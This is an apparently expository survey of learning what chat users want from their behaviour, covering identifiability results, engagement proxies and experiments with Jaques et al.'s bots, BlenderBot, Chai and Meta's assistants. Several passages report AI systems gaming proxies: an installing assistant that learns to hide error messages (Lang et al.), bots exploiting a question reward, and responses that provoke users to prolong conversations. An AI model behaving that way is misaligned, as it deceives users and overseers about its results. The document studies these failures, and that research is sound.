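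An even more damaging result is that a sensible-sounding explanation of a user's behaviour has an opposite that fits equally well. A user who likes short emails and mostly asks for what they like behaves exactly like one who likes long emails and mostly asks for the opposite of what they like. A program describing the second user needs only two more minus signs than a program describing the first, so favouring short programs does not distinguish a person's reward from its exact negative. An assistant that pursued the negative would work against the user.

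Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify every human bias and its strength, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and a person's own judgements may change. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is only a conjecture, and a long explanation can still be the shortest way to generate very intricate behaviour. A physicist could likewise replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. The main difficulty remains, however, because the reversed explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture.

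In a poker game, Alice has a strong hand, Bob bets as if his were stronger, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win because her cards are strong. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think he probably will because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Someone who knew Alice could probably tell which was true by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but they would be relying on many assumptions about how people think.

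### Ambiguities that do no harm

Even unlimited data may only narrow a reward down to a group of candidates. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call such a reward partially identifiable. For several kinds of data, they work out which rewards belong to the same group. A developer doesn't need to know the exact reward if every reward in the group leads to the same policy.

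Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt is harmless, for instance. Scores of 3 and 1 favour the first response exactly as much as scores of 103 and 101. Longer conversations allow a more general version called potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns a number to each situation, with 0 for the end of the conversation, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that γ is 1 and that Φ is 5 whenever the assistant knows the landlord's name. The assistant gains five points on learning the name and loses them when the conversation ends. The bonus cancels out, so the best policy stays the same.

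Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best either, so not knowing κ is often harmless. But when training uses a KL penalty, doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, and the policy moves further from its starting model.

The two rankings in the leaving example differ by more than an added constant or a positive multiplier. This ambiguity comes from not knowing the behaviour model. Skalse and colleagues assume the developer has the right model, but point out that this condition rarely holds for real data.

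Ambiguity that is harmless in one setting can also cause harm in another. Suppose the assistant advises people to phone their landlord, and half of the landlords answer. Users' behaviour may reveal only that the advice is worth 5 on average. It could be worth 10 when the landlord answers and 0 otherwise, or 6 when the landlord answers and 4 otherwise. In a city where nine landlords in ten answer, the advice would be worth 9 in the first case and 5.8 in the second. If advising people to write a letter is worth 7, the developer can't tell whether the assistant should recommend a letter or a call. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the reward depends on what happens next, a reward learned from behaviour in one environment may take almost any value wherever the new environment works differently.

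Their results also show that mistakes can be informative. A person who never errs always picks the better of two drafts, so their choices don't reveal how much better it is. Under the Boltzmann model, people err less often as the difference in quality grows, so the frequency of errors reveals the size of the difference. A developer needs to know that size when outcomes are uncertain, for example to choose between a response that is either excellent or useless and one that is reliably decent. But the estimate can be wrong if people's errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

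### The options a user had

The formula also contains the set C, which the log doesn't record. Jeon and colleagues argue that a signal has meaning only relative to what else the person could have done. To interpret a signal, they specify the set of options and then what each option leads to, which they call its grounding. For example, a person can either switch off a robot, which keeps it where it is, or do nothing, which lets it do whatever it was about to do. Switching it off is therefore evidence that the person preferred a stationary robot to the rest of its plan.

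When a user leaves a chat they could have continued, leaving is evidence about the response. But if the user had reached the daily message limit, leaving was the only option. The sum in the formula then has a single term, and the probability of leaving is 1 whatever the response was worth. A developer who assumed that the user could have stayed would mistake the effect of the limit for the user's opinion of the response.

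The meaning of feedback also depends on which buttons a product offers. If it offers only a heart, a user who dislikes an answer and one who feels neutral about it both leave it unmarked. If it adds a thumbs-down, leaving an answer unmarked becomes weak evidence that it was acceptable. The meaning of a thumbs-down may in turn depend on what the user expected. Jeon and colleagues cite studies finding that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore treat punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected. If users of an assistant do the same, an answer that delights a newcomer could get a thumbs-down from a regular user who expects better.

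The instructions a user could have given but didn't also help show what they want. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, a user who responds to a draft email with "make it shorter" could have written "start again", which suggests that the email's content was roughly right.

A choice also reveals nothing about how much a user values features that all the options share. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a person compares two routes a robot could take across a room. Both reach the same goal, but one crosses a rug. The choice shows whether the person minds the robot going on the rug, but not whether they care about the goal. Similarly, a user who picks between two polite drafts gives no evidence of how much they value politeness.

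The developer has to guess which options the user was choosing between, and may guess wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies these errors and finds that some kinds make no difference on average, while others change the inferred reward and the robot's performance. A developer therefore needs to know which options are missing or wrongly included, as well as how many.

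### Answers that users cannot check

A user with clear wishes and plenty of options can still reward a bad answer if they can't tell that it is bad. Suppose the person with the broken boiler asks who has to pay for the repair. They think a correct but hedged answer has a 60% chance of being right, and a wrong but confident one a 90% chance. If a right answer is worth 10 to them and a wrong one −10, they would expect the hedged answer to be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 and the confident one 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. They could then rationally prefer the confident answer, even though its true value is −10 and the hedged answer's is 10.

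*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses feedback from people who see only part of what an AI system has done. In the paper's model, people form beliefs about the rest and judge the result by its average value under those beliefs. For example, a ChatGPT user can give a thumbs-up to an answer based on web pages they have never seen. Standard training on such feedback favours whatever looks best to the user.

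A policy can look better to users in two harmful ways. In deceptive inflation, users overestimate the results more than they would under the best policy. In overjustification, the policy delivers less real value than the best policy, but users underestimate the results less. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead. Lang and colleagues prove that if training leads to a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse, that policy must show at least one of the two. The proof applies when the same events always look the same to the user.

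"When Your AIs Deceive You" (Lang et al., 2024) gives examples of an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log of messages. In one, the assistant can suppress the error messages from a failed installation. A user who sees no message may conclude that the assistant never tried, which seems better than a failure. Unless users are suspicious enough, the assistant learns to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation produces no message by default. Users who suspect that the assistant skipped the job lead it to print a long report that they would rather not read. Suspicion can therefore stop the assistant from hiding errors, but it also encourages the assistant to prove its work unnecessarily. A chat assistant with distrustful users might similarly pad correct answers with references that nobody wants.

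Lang and colleagues show that knowing exactly what users believe sometimes solves the problem for the developer, but in other cases even unlimited feedback leaves several rewards possible. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to suppress errors. The feedback therefore reveals only the average value of the two outcomes, and one of the rewards that fit it would encourage the assistant to suppress errors.

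The researchers tested the idea in four versions of these toy examples, using simulated people whose beliefs they knew. Standard training failed in all four, while training that took the beliefs into account found the best policy in three. In one of those three, several rewards still fitted the feedback, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also proved that, where the feedback determines the answer, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But real users' beliefs differ, and a developer would have to estimate them for a far larger range of situations.

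### Impulses and considered wishes

People may also know what they are getting and still regret taking it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill.

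Their model describes someone going through items on a platform, such as posts or videos. The person has a considered self, which weighs up the value of continuing, and an impulsive self, which reacts only to the latest item. While the considered self is interested, each item is worth v on average, and after each one its interest continues with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of what the person could have been doing instead. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If the person visits at all, the expected value of a session and the expected number of items are

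value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items that the considered self wants. The second covers the items the person then consumes on impulse, each of which brings no benefit and a loss of W.

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1, q is 1/2 and p is 0. The person consumes two items on average, and the session is worth 2. If better content raises q to 2/3, the average rises to three items and the value to 3. If the platform instead makes its content harder to stop consuming and raises p to 1/2, the average also rises to three items, but the value falls to 1. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which change occurred.

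Sessions keep getting longer as p rises to 2/3, where they average four items and the value is 0. Above 2/3, the considered self decides not to visit. A platform that measured success by session length would see steady improvement until its users suddenly quit.

Sessions can also get longer while the user gets less value from them, even without any impulse. If v drops to 1.2 and q rises to 0.8, the user consumes five items with a total value of 1, instead of two items with a total value of 2. An assistant could cause something similar by spreading one useful answer over five messages.

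The model is theoretical and describes feeds rather than conversations. A chat user has to type the next message, which leaves more time for second thoughts. Even so, a conversation may be long because the user was working productively or because they found it hard to stop. As evidence that the conflict is real, Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media did not appear less happy, and some seemed happier.

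A platform can look for signs of which case it is in. It might ask people how they felt about their sessions and check whether they felt better about the longer ones. It can also count return visits, since in the model the considered self decides whether to come back. Or it can insert a break. If many people leave as soon as they get one, impulse was probably keeping them there. Kleinberg and colleagues caution that some of these conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about how a feature affects people, not only on the data.

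They also assume that what a person wants on reflection is what the person really wants. Many people would agree, but behaviour can't establish it. Others might say that a tired person really did want an evening of idle videos, whatever that person said about it the next morning.

### What assumptions about people can recover

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

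In the leaving example, Response 1 must be better if satisfied users leave more often than dissatisfied ones and each group leaves at the same rate after either response. How much better depends on those rates. With the rates in the table, 75% of users would be satisfied with Response 1 and 25% with Response 2. If all satisfied users left and all dissatisfied ones stayed, the figures would be 70% and 50%. These assumptions are plausible for quick factual questions but much less so for an assistant that people talk to for company, so a developer would need evidence from the product in question.

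A second signal can supply evidence of what a user wants if the developer already knows what that signal means. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) treats a user's "value" as a hidden variable behind several signals. The developer needs to know how likely value is when a signal is present and when it is absent, but only for one of the signals. The paper describes a version of this method used on Twitter with millions of people.

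Suppose a survey has shown that 90% of users who press a "solved" button are satisfied, compared with 30% of those who don't. If 76% of the first group and 52% of the second leave, then

0.9a + 0.1d = 76%

0.3a + 0.7d = 52%

The only solution is a = 80% and d = 40%, which rules out the opposite ranking. This calculation assumes that satisfaction is the only link between pressing the button and leaving. It would fail if people pressed the button to close the chat. The survey also has to be right, since any error in it carries over to all the other signals.

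Developers can learn a behaviour model from tasks in which they already know the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that used such tasks to estimate how reliably people choose, or what they believe about their surroundings. One study could estimate people's driving skill because nobody wants to hit an obstacle. A chat developer could give volunteers a question with a known answer and observe how often they leave after getting the answer. This would give values for a and d if people behave the same way on an assigned task as on their own. But volunteers might well give up earlier or later than someone with a broken boiler.

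Changing the environment is another way to test an explanation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that such experiments could identify a reward, because explanations that fit equally well in one environment may predict different behaviour in another. In the leaving example, a developer could randomly give some users a deliberately worse answer and see whether more of them left. If users can tell that the answer is worse, this would show whether leaving is a good or a bad sign for that kind of question, though it would require giving some people bad answers.

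Jeon and colleagues give some support for the assumption of noisy rationality. They point to its wide use in psychology and economics, and derive it for people who settle for an option that is good enough on average. The assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because an observer who relies on it will interpret the mistake as a preference. An observer who knows about the mistake can allow for it, and may even learn more than they would from a rational person. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with a different reward in each direction. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't reveal which one they prefer, while an overoptimistic person reveals it by taking the risk and heading for the larger reward.

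New users may make mistakes because they don't yet know what the assistant can do. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) don't assume that people already choose well. They make the weaker assumption that people improve over time. In one version, the person's choices approach the Boltzmann model. In another, the average shortfall between the person's choices and the best choice in hindsight shrinks towards zero. The researchers prove that this assumption allows guarantees for inferring preferences in some settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

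Combining signals also narrows down what a user might want. Jeon and colleagues multiply the signals' probabilities if the signals are independent once the reward is fixed. Suppose that half of users are satisfied, and that satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to leave and six times as likely to copy the answer. If a user copies the answer and leaves, multiplying gives odds of satisfaction of 12 to 1, or about 92%. But if everyone who copies an answer then leaves to use it, leaving adds no information, and the odds should be 6 to 1, or about 86%. Treating related signals as independent would therefore make the developer overconfident. The ratios of two and six are also assumptions about behaviour, so even with more signals, the developer still needs at least one whose meaning is known.

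A user's own words are often the best evidence of what they want. A user who responds to a draft email to their landlord with "make it shorter" shows what to change and in which direction, information that leaving the conversation wouldn't provide. Formally, the message is still only behaviour, and it also fits Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which the user asks for the opposite of what they want. To reject that explanation, a developer has to assume that people usually ask for what they want. Everyday experience supports this assumption, since someone who kept asking for the opposite would keep getting the wrong thing and have good reason to stop. The assumption is weaker when people have another motive, as when users praise a harmful answer to get more like it. Even if it holds, the developer still doesn't know whether the user wants all emails to be shorter or just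 this one, or whether a shorter email would work better on the landlord.

If any of these assumptions is wrong, it can make the inferred reward less accurate. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a mistaken model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

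## Rewards built by hand from conversational cues

Behaviour alone can't show what a user wants, because several reward functions may fit the same log. A developer can still decide in advance which user behaviour counts as good and reward a chatbot for eliciting it. Between 2019 and 2023, several research teams did this with cues such as laughter, cheerful replies and long conversations. Their chatbots were poor by today's standards, and newer methods have largely replaced theirs. But the researchers often changed only the cue and kept the chatbot and the log the same, so their results show how the choice of cue affects what a chatbot learns.

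### From thirty cues to eight

For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues built a website where people could talk to more than 40 small chatbots trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. For a fuller study in 2020, Jaques and colleagues collected 46,061 exchanges, each a user's message and a bot's response. They removed profanities, one-character responses and invalid messages so that new bots wouldn't learn from them, which left 45,179 exchanges.

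The team then wrote 30 candidate rewards. Some scored the bot's behaviour, some the user's reaction, and others how closely the bot's response matched what the user had said. The formulas were simple. One gave a response half a point for containing a question word such as "why" and another half for a question mark. The laughter reward counted strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's next message, so a sarcastic "lol" counted as much as a delighted one. To measure sentiment, the researchers used a model that predicts which of 64 emojis would go with a message, and gave each emoji a positive or negative weight by hand.

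They chose among these rewards using upvotes and downvotes from the website, keeping a reward if upvoted responses scored higher on it than downvoted ones. Eight passed: the user's sentiment, the user's laughter, two measures of similarity between the user's message and the response, the bot's sentiment, the bot's questions, and two penalties for repetition. Conversation length, which had made up about 12% of the reward in the 2019 study, failed because people had not upvoted responses from long conversations any more than others.

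Votes were too rare to train on, so it was sensible to use them to check more plentiful signals. However, the test covered only responses from the old bots. People may upvote a cheerful response when most responses are flat, but tire of a bot that is always cheerful. There was even less evidence for the weights, which the researchers chose by trying three sets, talking to the resulting bots and keeping the set they liked best.

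### Learning from a fixed log

The team used offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from stored data and lets developers test a policy before anyone else uses it. They didn't want to train a bot while it was talking to the public, and cited a chatbot that Microsoft had deleted within 24 hours in 2016 after it turned offensive.

Their starting point was Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each possible action. Here the action is the next word, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000, and the situation s is the conversation so far. The estimate for choosing word a is

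Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the conversation after the word has been added, and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum runs over every possible next word a′. Each estimate therefore depends on another estimate, namely that of the best word to say next.

The method can overestimate words and responses that the log doesn't contain. Suppose a user writes "hey, what's up?" and every bot in the log replied with a friendly greeting, which the method correctly values at 0.5. Ten other replies never occur in the log. Each has a true value of 0.2, but the method's estimates range from −0.3 to 0.7. These estimates may be right on average, but the policy picks the reply with the highest one, so it replaces the greeting with a reply worth less than half as much. The error also carries back to the estimates for earlier words. With γ at 0.5, the setting the researchers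 used, overestimating the best next word by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the estimate for the current word.

A policy that can talk to people corrects this mistake when it tries the overrated reply, receives a reward of 0.2 and lowers its estimate. A policy that learns from a fixed log never gets that correction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it with a simulated robot. They trained two copies of the same algorithm on the same data at the same time, but only one copy controlled the robot. The other copy did much worse in every trial. In another test, all the data came from an expert. The learner overestimated the value of actions the expert would not have taken and soon began to choose them.

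The chatbot that Jaques and colleagues trained with plain Q-learning failed in a similar way. It exploited the reward for questions by asking them constantly, made every response as long as the system allowed, and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" This happened partly because the chatbot was rewarded for a question mark whether or not the question made sense. Q-learning had also assigned high values to language that did not appear in the log.

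### Staying close to the starting model

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy was to restrict the policy to actions resembling those in the data. The chatbot team instead used a KL penalty, with the original language model as the starting model. They maximised

L(q) = E[r(τ)] / c − KL(q ‖ p)

where τ is a sequence of words, r(τ) its reward, q the probabilities the policy gives to such sequences, and p those of the starting model. E stands for the average over the sequences that the policy produces. Multiplying everything by c gives the reward minus c times the KL term, so c does the same job as β in the formula for RLHF. For a single word, the quantity to maximise becomes

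r(s, a) / c + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives the word. The middle term penalises words that are unlikely under the starting model. The last term favours spreading probability over several words, which makes the policy less likely to produce the same response every time.

The team set c to 2. If the policy always chose a word to which the starting model gave a 1% chance, the penalty would be 4.6, and the word would need a reward of 9.2 to offset it. For a word with a 50% chance, a reward of about 1.4 would be enough. The penalty therefore discourages nonsense even when the method overestimates how much people will like it.

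As a second safeguard against overestimation, they calculated each future value five times, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and used the lowest result. Where the log held little data, the five results tended to differ widely, so the lowest was well below the average.

### More positive replies, lower ratings

Jaques and colleagues then recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to talk to the bots. After at least six turns with a bot, each person rated it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total between 5 and 35. The table also shows votes on individual responses and a combined score for the positive behaviour that each bot drew from users, both in standard deviations from the average.

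| Bot | Total rating | Diversity | Votes | Positive behaviour elicited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 16.03 | 4.05 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Softened Q-learning with KL penalty | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Adapted version of Fujimoto and colleagues' method | 10.17 | 3.22 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 | 1.15 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

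The KL penalty raised the total from 8.70 to 12.18, but the starting model, which had learned nothing from the users' reactions, scored 16.03. Each bot received about 40 ratings, and the 95% confidence intervals for 12.18 and 16.03 don't overlap.

The bots with a KL penalty did succeed at part of what they were trained to do. People wrote more positive messages to them than to the starting model, and laughed more. The softened version, which replaces the maximum in the formula with a smoother average, drew the most positive behaviour but received a lower rating than the ordinary version. Votes followed the ratings, with the starting model well ahead, so people were apparently being pleasant to bots they didn't think were very good.

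Jaques and colleagues had seen something similar in 2019, when the bot that drew the most positive behaviour from users in its best conversations did not get the highest ratings. They concluded that the rewards were "not a perfect proxy for human judgments of quality". The bots had shifted towards polite, cheerful and supportive language, and the one trained to make people laugh became especially supportive. Users may well answer a kind remark kindly even when they find the conversation dull.

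### Was the reward at fault?

The trained bots also repeated themselves, so the proxy may not be the only reason for their low ratings. Diversity fell the most of the five ratings, accounting for 1.40 points of the 3.85-point gap between the starting model and the best trained bot. Excluding diversity, the trained bot would still be 2.45 points behind, although repetition may have lowered the other ratings too.

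Two penalties for repetition made up 30% of the reward's total weight, but the bots became more repetitive. The researchers suspected that the log of 45,179 exchanges was too small, so the policy might have settled on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

More data did not obviously help, however. In the 2019 study, which used 14,232 exchanges, the best comparable bot scored 14.67, about four points below the 18.59 of the model it started from. The gap was similar a year later with 45,179 exchanges, about three times the data. This is only weak evidence against the small-data explanation, since the two studies used different starting models, and 45,179 exchanges is still very few for a policy choosing among 20,000 words.

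A better test comes from the bots that Jaques and colleagues trained on one reward at a time, using the same log and the KL penalty. Their total ratings were:

| Single reward | Total rating | Positive behaviour elicited |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 15.48 | 0.05 |
| Word overlap with the user | 14.60 | −0.18 |
| Upvotes and downvotes | 14.53 | −0.07 |
| User's sentiment | 14.40 | 0.05 |
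| User's laughter | 14.28 | 0.01 |
| Asking questions | 14.05 | 0.09 |
| Similarity of meaning to the user's message | 12.85 | −0.11 |
| Bot's own sentiment | 12.05 | 0.14 |

The bot trained to avoid repetition came within 0.55 points of the starting model, well inside the margin of error. Training on a small log therefore didn't necessarily produce a bad bot, and the choice of reward mattered a great deal. Combining good cues does not necessarily produce a good reward. All eight bots trained on single rewards scored higher than the softened version trained on the combined reward, which scored 11.30, although six of those single rewards were included in the combination unchanged.

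The bot trained to sound positive drew the most positive behaviour from users but received the lowest rating. This is the study's clearest case of a proxy failing, because the warmth of users' replies was a poor guide to how they rated the bot.

The researchers also argued that implicit signals worked better than votes because people voted too rarely for the policy to learn much from them. Their evidence is weak. The bot trained on user sentiment beat the one trained on votes by 0.07 points on the quality question, but the vote-trained bot had a slightly higher total. With about 40 ratings each, neither difference means much. No bot trained on a single reward clearly improved on the starting model.

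### What users respond to in BlenderBot's log

Three years later, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used a far larger log of conversations between the public and BlenderBot, Meta's chatbot. The log ran from August 2022 to January 2023 and held 3.1 million messages from users and as many from the bot.

Leaving BlenderBot's parameters unchanged avoided the difficulties of Q-learning. For each signal, a trained classifier predicted whether a response would lead to it. BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate responses, and the system showed the one with the highest predicted score. This limits how far the bot can stray, since it can only say things it might have said anyway, but a strong preference for one kind of candidate can still change its character.

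One signal was whether the user replied. Another was whether the next message had at least 20 words, which could mean the user was interested, though the researchers noted that a long reply might be a tirade. Other signals required a message of at least five words with positive sentiment or joy. The researchers also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send, but they dropped that signal because the classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. How long a conversation continues apparently depends on much besides the current response.

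Crowdworkers compared the selected responses with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 labelled their properties. The table leaves out ties.

| Signal | Preferred new response | Preferred ordinary response | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | – | 17% | 9% |
| User replies | 32% | 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Next message has 20 words or more | 43% | 31% | 17% | 12.5% |
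| Positive sentiment, 5 words or more | 38% | 31.5% | 9.5% | 6% |
| Joy, 5 words or more | 36.5% | 27% | 8.5% | 6% |

Optimising for a reply made the bot more provocative, but people didn't like its responses any more. Pang and colleagues suggest that a controversial remark may provoke the user into replying again. Users were also already very likely to reply to ordinary responses, which the classifier scored at 0.957 out of 1 on average. That left little room for improvement, so the selection may have depended on whatever features raised the score slightly. Optimising for joy halved the share of controversial responses, and crowdworkers preferred the results.

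The long-reply signal won the largest share of preference comparisons, but it also made the bot unfriendly more often, so a developer who looked only at behaviour would have chosen joy. Both signals led the bot to ask for more information in nearly half of its responses, up from about a third. Some of the questions were off-topic, perhaps because an irrelevant question still keeps a conversation going.

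The percentages for behaviour come from 200 responses per signal. The rise from 17% to 24.5% is therefore from 34 responses to 49, which could partly be chance, and the figures for unfriendliness involve even fewer cases. The fall to 8.5% is more convincing. The researchers agreed with GPT-3.5's labels more than 90% of the time, but they didn't trust it to choose the better response, because its choices had matched theirs in only 64.5% of cases, compared with 86% for the crowdworkers' choices.

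The preference results are also somewhat uncertain. The team collected a second hundred comparisons only for signals that had done well enough in the first hundred, which slightly favours those signals. When crowdworkers compared the joyful responses with those to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability, the advantage shrank to 33% against 29% and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the improvement may have come simply from choosing among 20 candidates, rather than from using joy to choose.

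A less controversial bot isn't always better. Pang and colleagues point out that it may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger about an injustice. A user who needs to talk about a bereavement is unlikely to reply with joy, however good the response is.

### Getting users to come back

Pang and colleagues judged single responses, but the company behind the chat app Chai could measure what users did over the following weeks. Chai's users talk with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled responses automatically from the app's records and used these "pseudo-labels" in place of labels from paid annotators.

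One label marked a response as good if the user sent another message, or in some versions several more. Another marked it as bad if the user pressed the retry button to get a different response. A third used the star ratings the app requested for 5% of responses. A reward model learned to predict the label, and the app generated four responses to each message and showed the one the reward model scored highest.

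Star ratings were of limited use. About 84% of them were the maximum of four stars, and a model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. Models trained to predict at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9–10%, so avoiding bad responses seemed to matter more than aiming for the top rating.

The main experiment assigned each group of new users one of three reward models, or none, for 30 days. The figures are relative to the group without a reward model.

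| Reward model's target | Average conversation length | Users still returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that predicted continuation produced by far the longest conversations, but it retained only half as many extra users as the model that predicted retries, a difference larger than the margins of error. Irvine and colleagues had assumed that captivating responses lead to both longer conversations and more return visits. Their results show that a developer can make conversations much longer while increasing return visits far less.

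Some people retry because they enjoy seeing variations, but the result also suggests that most retries on Chai had other reasons. Otherwise, training against retries would probably not have brought more people back.

Conversation length also depends on factors unrelated to what the bot says. Delaying responses by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%. A developer would have to account for this effect when using conversation length to compare a slow model with a fast one.

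Retention is a better proxy than session length if, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, impulse prolongs sessions but doesn't bring people back. But people may return to a companion app out of enjoyment, loneliness or habit. Irvine and colleagues did not measure how users felt, what they gave up to spend time on the app, or whether they were glad they had. They also reported only relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would have returned anyway, an increase of 30.3% means about 13 in 100, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the three extra people were better off than those who left.

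Some developers still optimise for retention where the stakes are higher. *SAGE* (2026) describes an automated method for improving the standing instructions of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. The method tests new versions on real users and measures success mainly by whether they return the next day. The developers considered clinical measures such as the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about depression symptoms. But surveys burden users and many people stop answering them, whereas the app records retention automatically.

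Ash's developers defend retention as a proxy with evidence that people who used Ash more also improved more on the PHQ-9. That makes the proxy more plausible here than on an entertainment app. But people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using a chatbot, and those it doesn't help may leave, so the association doesn't establish that a version with higher retention would relieve more depression. The developers also argue that users have to stay before anyone can measure long-term effects on their health. Retention alone would not reveal safety problems or sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users against their interests, and the developers reject versions that do worse on tests of either.

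### What has replaced these methods

Developers of large chatbots now let the current policy generate new responses, score these with a reward model and adjust the policy accordingly. They now rarely run Q-learning over single words from an old log. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this kind of training over 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For the later versions, Meta used a variant of GRPO, a method that generates several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves.

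Hand-written formulas for laughter or question marks have also disappeared. Meta trained its main reward model on comparisons by paid annotators, because the team found users' behaviour noisy even after heavy filtering. The team also trained models to predict five user signals, including whether the user would continue within ten minutes, but kept only continuation and the thumbs-up. They used these two signals to select training examples, and describe their use in reinforcement learning as an open question.

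Fresh data matters in this approach for much the same reason as in Fujimoto and colleagues' robot experiment. When Nie and colleagues trained the same model on prompts from its latest conversations rather than from earlier versions' conversations, their measure of engagement among active users was 10.6% higher. But the policy can still exploit the reward model's mistakes, as happened with version 12. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored it higher than the previous version 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 also used far more emojis. When Meta tried it on real users for a week, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

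The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the policy has overfitted to the reward model. Live tests can expose an overrated policy in a way that a fixed log can't, because they show the developer how real users respond to it. But Meta's tests measured engagement, which was also the goal of training. They could show that version 12 had failed to engage people, but it would have passed if it had kept them talking by provoking them.

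## Reward models trained on users' reactions in deployed products

The team behind Meta's AI characters left open whether the reward should include users' reactions, but another Meta team had already included them in 2025. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which responses users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark with a heart. They used this model to train new versions of the chatbot, which they then tested on the public.

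### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a response to react with a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one, but the service is so large that this is still plenty of data.

To compare hearts with other reactions, the team looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. Users whose ratio of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for other differences between users, such as how many prompts they wrote on the first day.

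These effects are small. If 40% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would raise the figure to about 42%, and a difference of ten percentage points is 100 times the average message's 0.1% chance of a heart. The association also doesn't show that more hearts would make people stay. People who already like a chatbot may both give it hearts and come back to it, in which case getting other users to give hearts might not affect whether they return.

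### From hearts to a reward model

A random million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the team built a training set of a million examples in which 100,000 had one. Each example consisted of a response, the prompt before it, up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. The team trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to predict the label. The extra hearts inflate the predictions, so that a response with a true chance of 0.1% would score about 10%, but they don't change the order of the predictions.

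The reward model had to learn from single responses, whereas annotators usually compare two. To find out how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one response from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at choosing the preferred response than one trained on the pairs. This suggests that losing the second response does little harm. The experiment didn't test how good hearts are as labels, because its labels came from annotators who had seen both responses and judged every pair, whereas hearts come from the few users who choose to give them.

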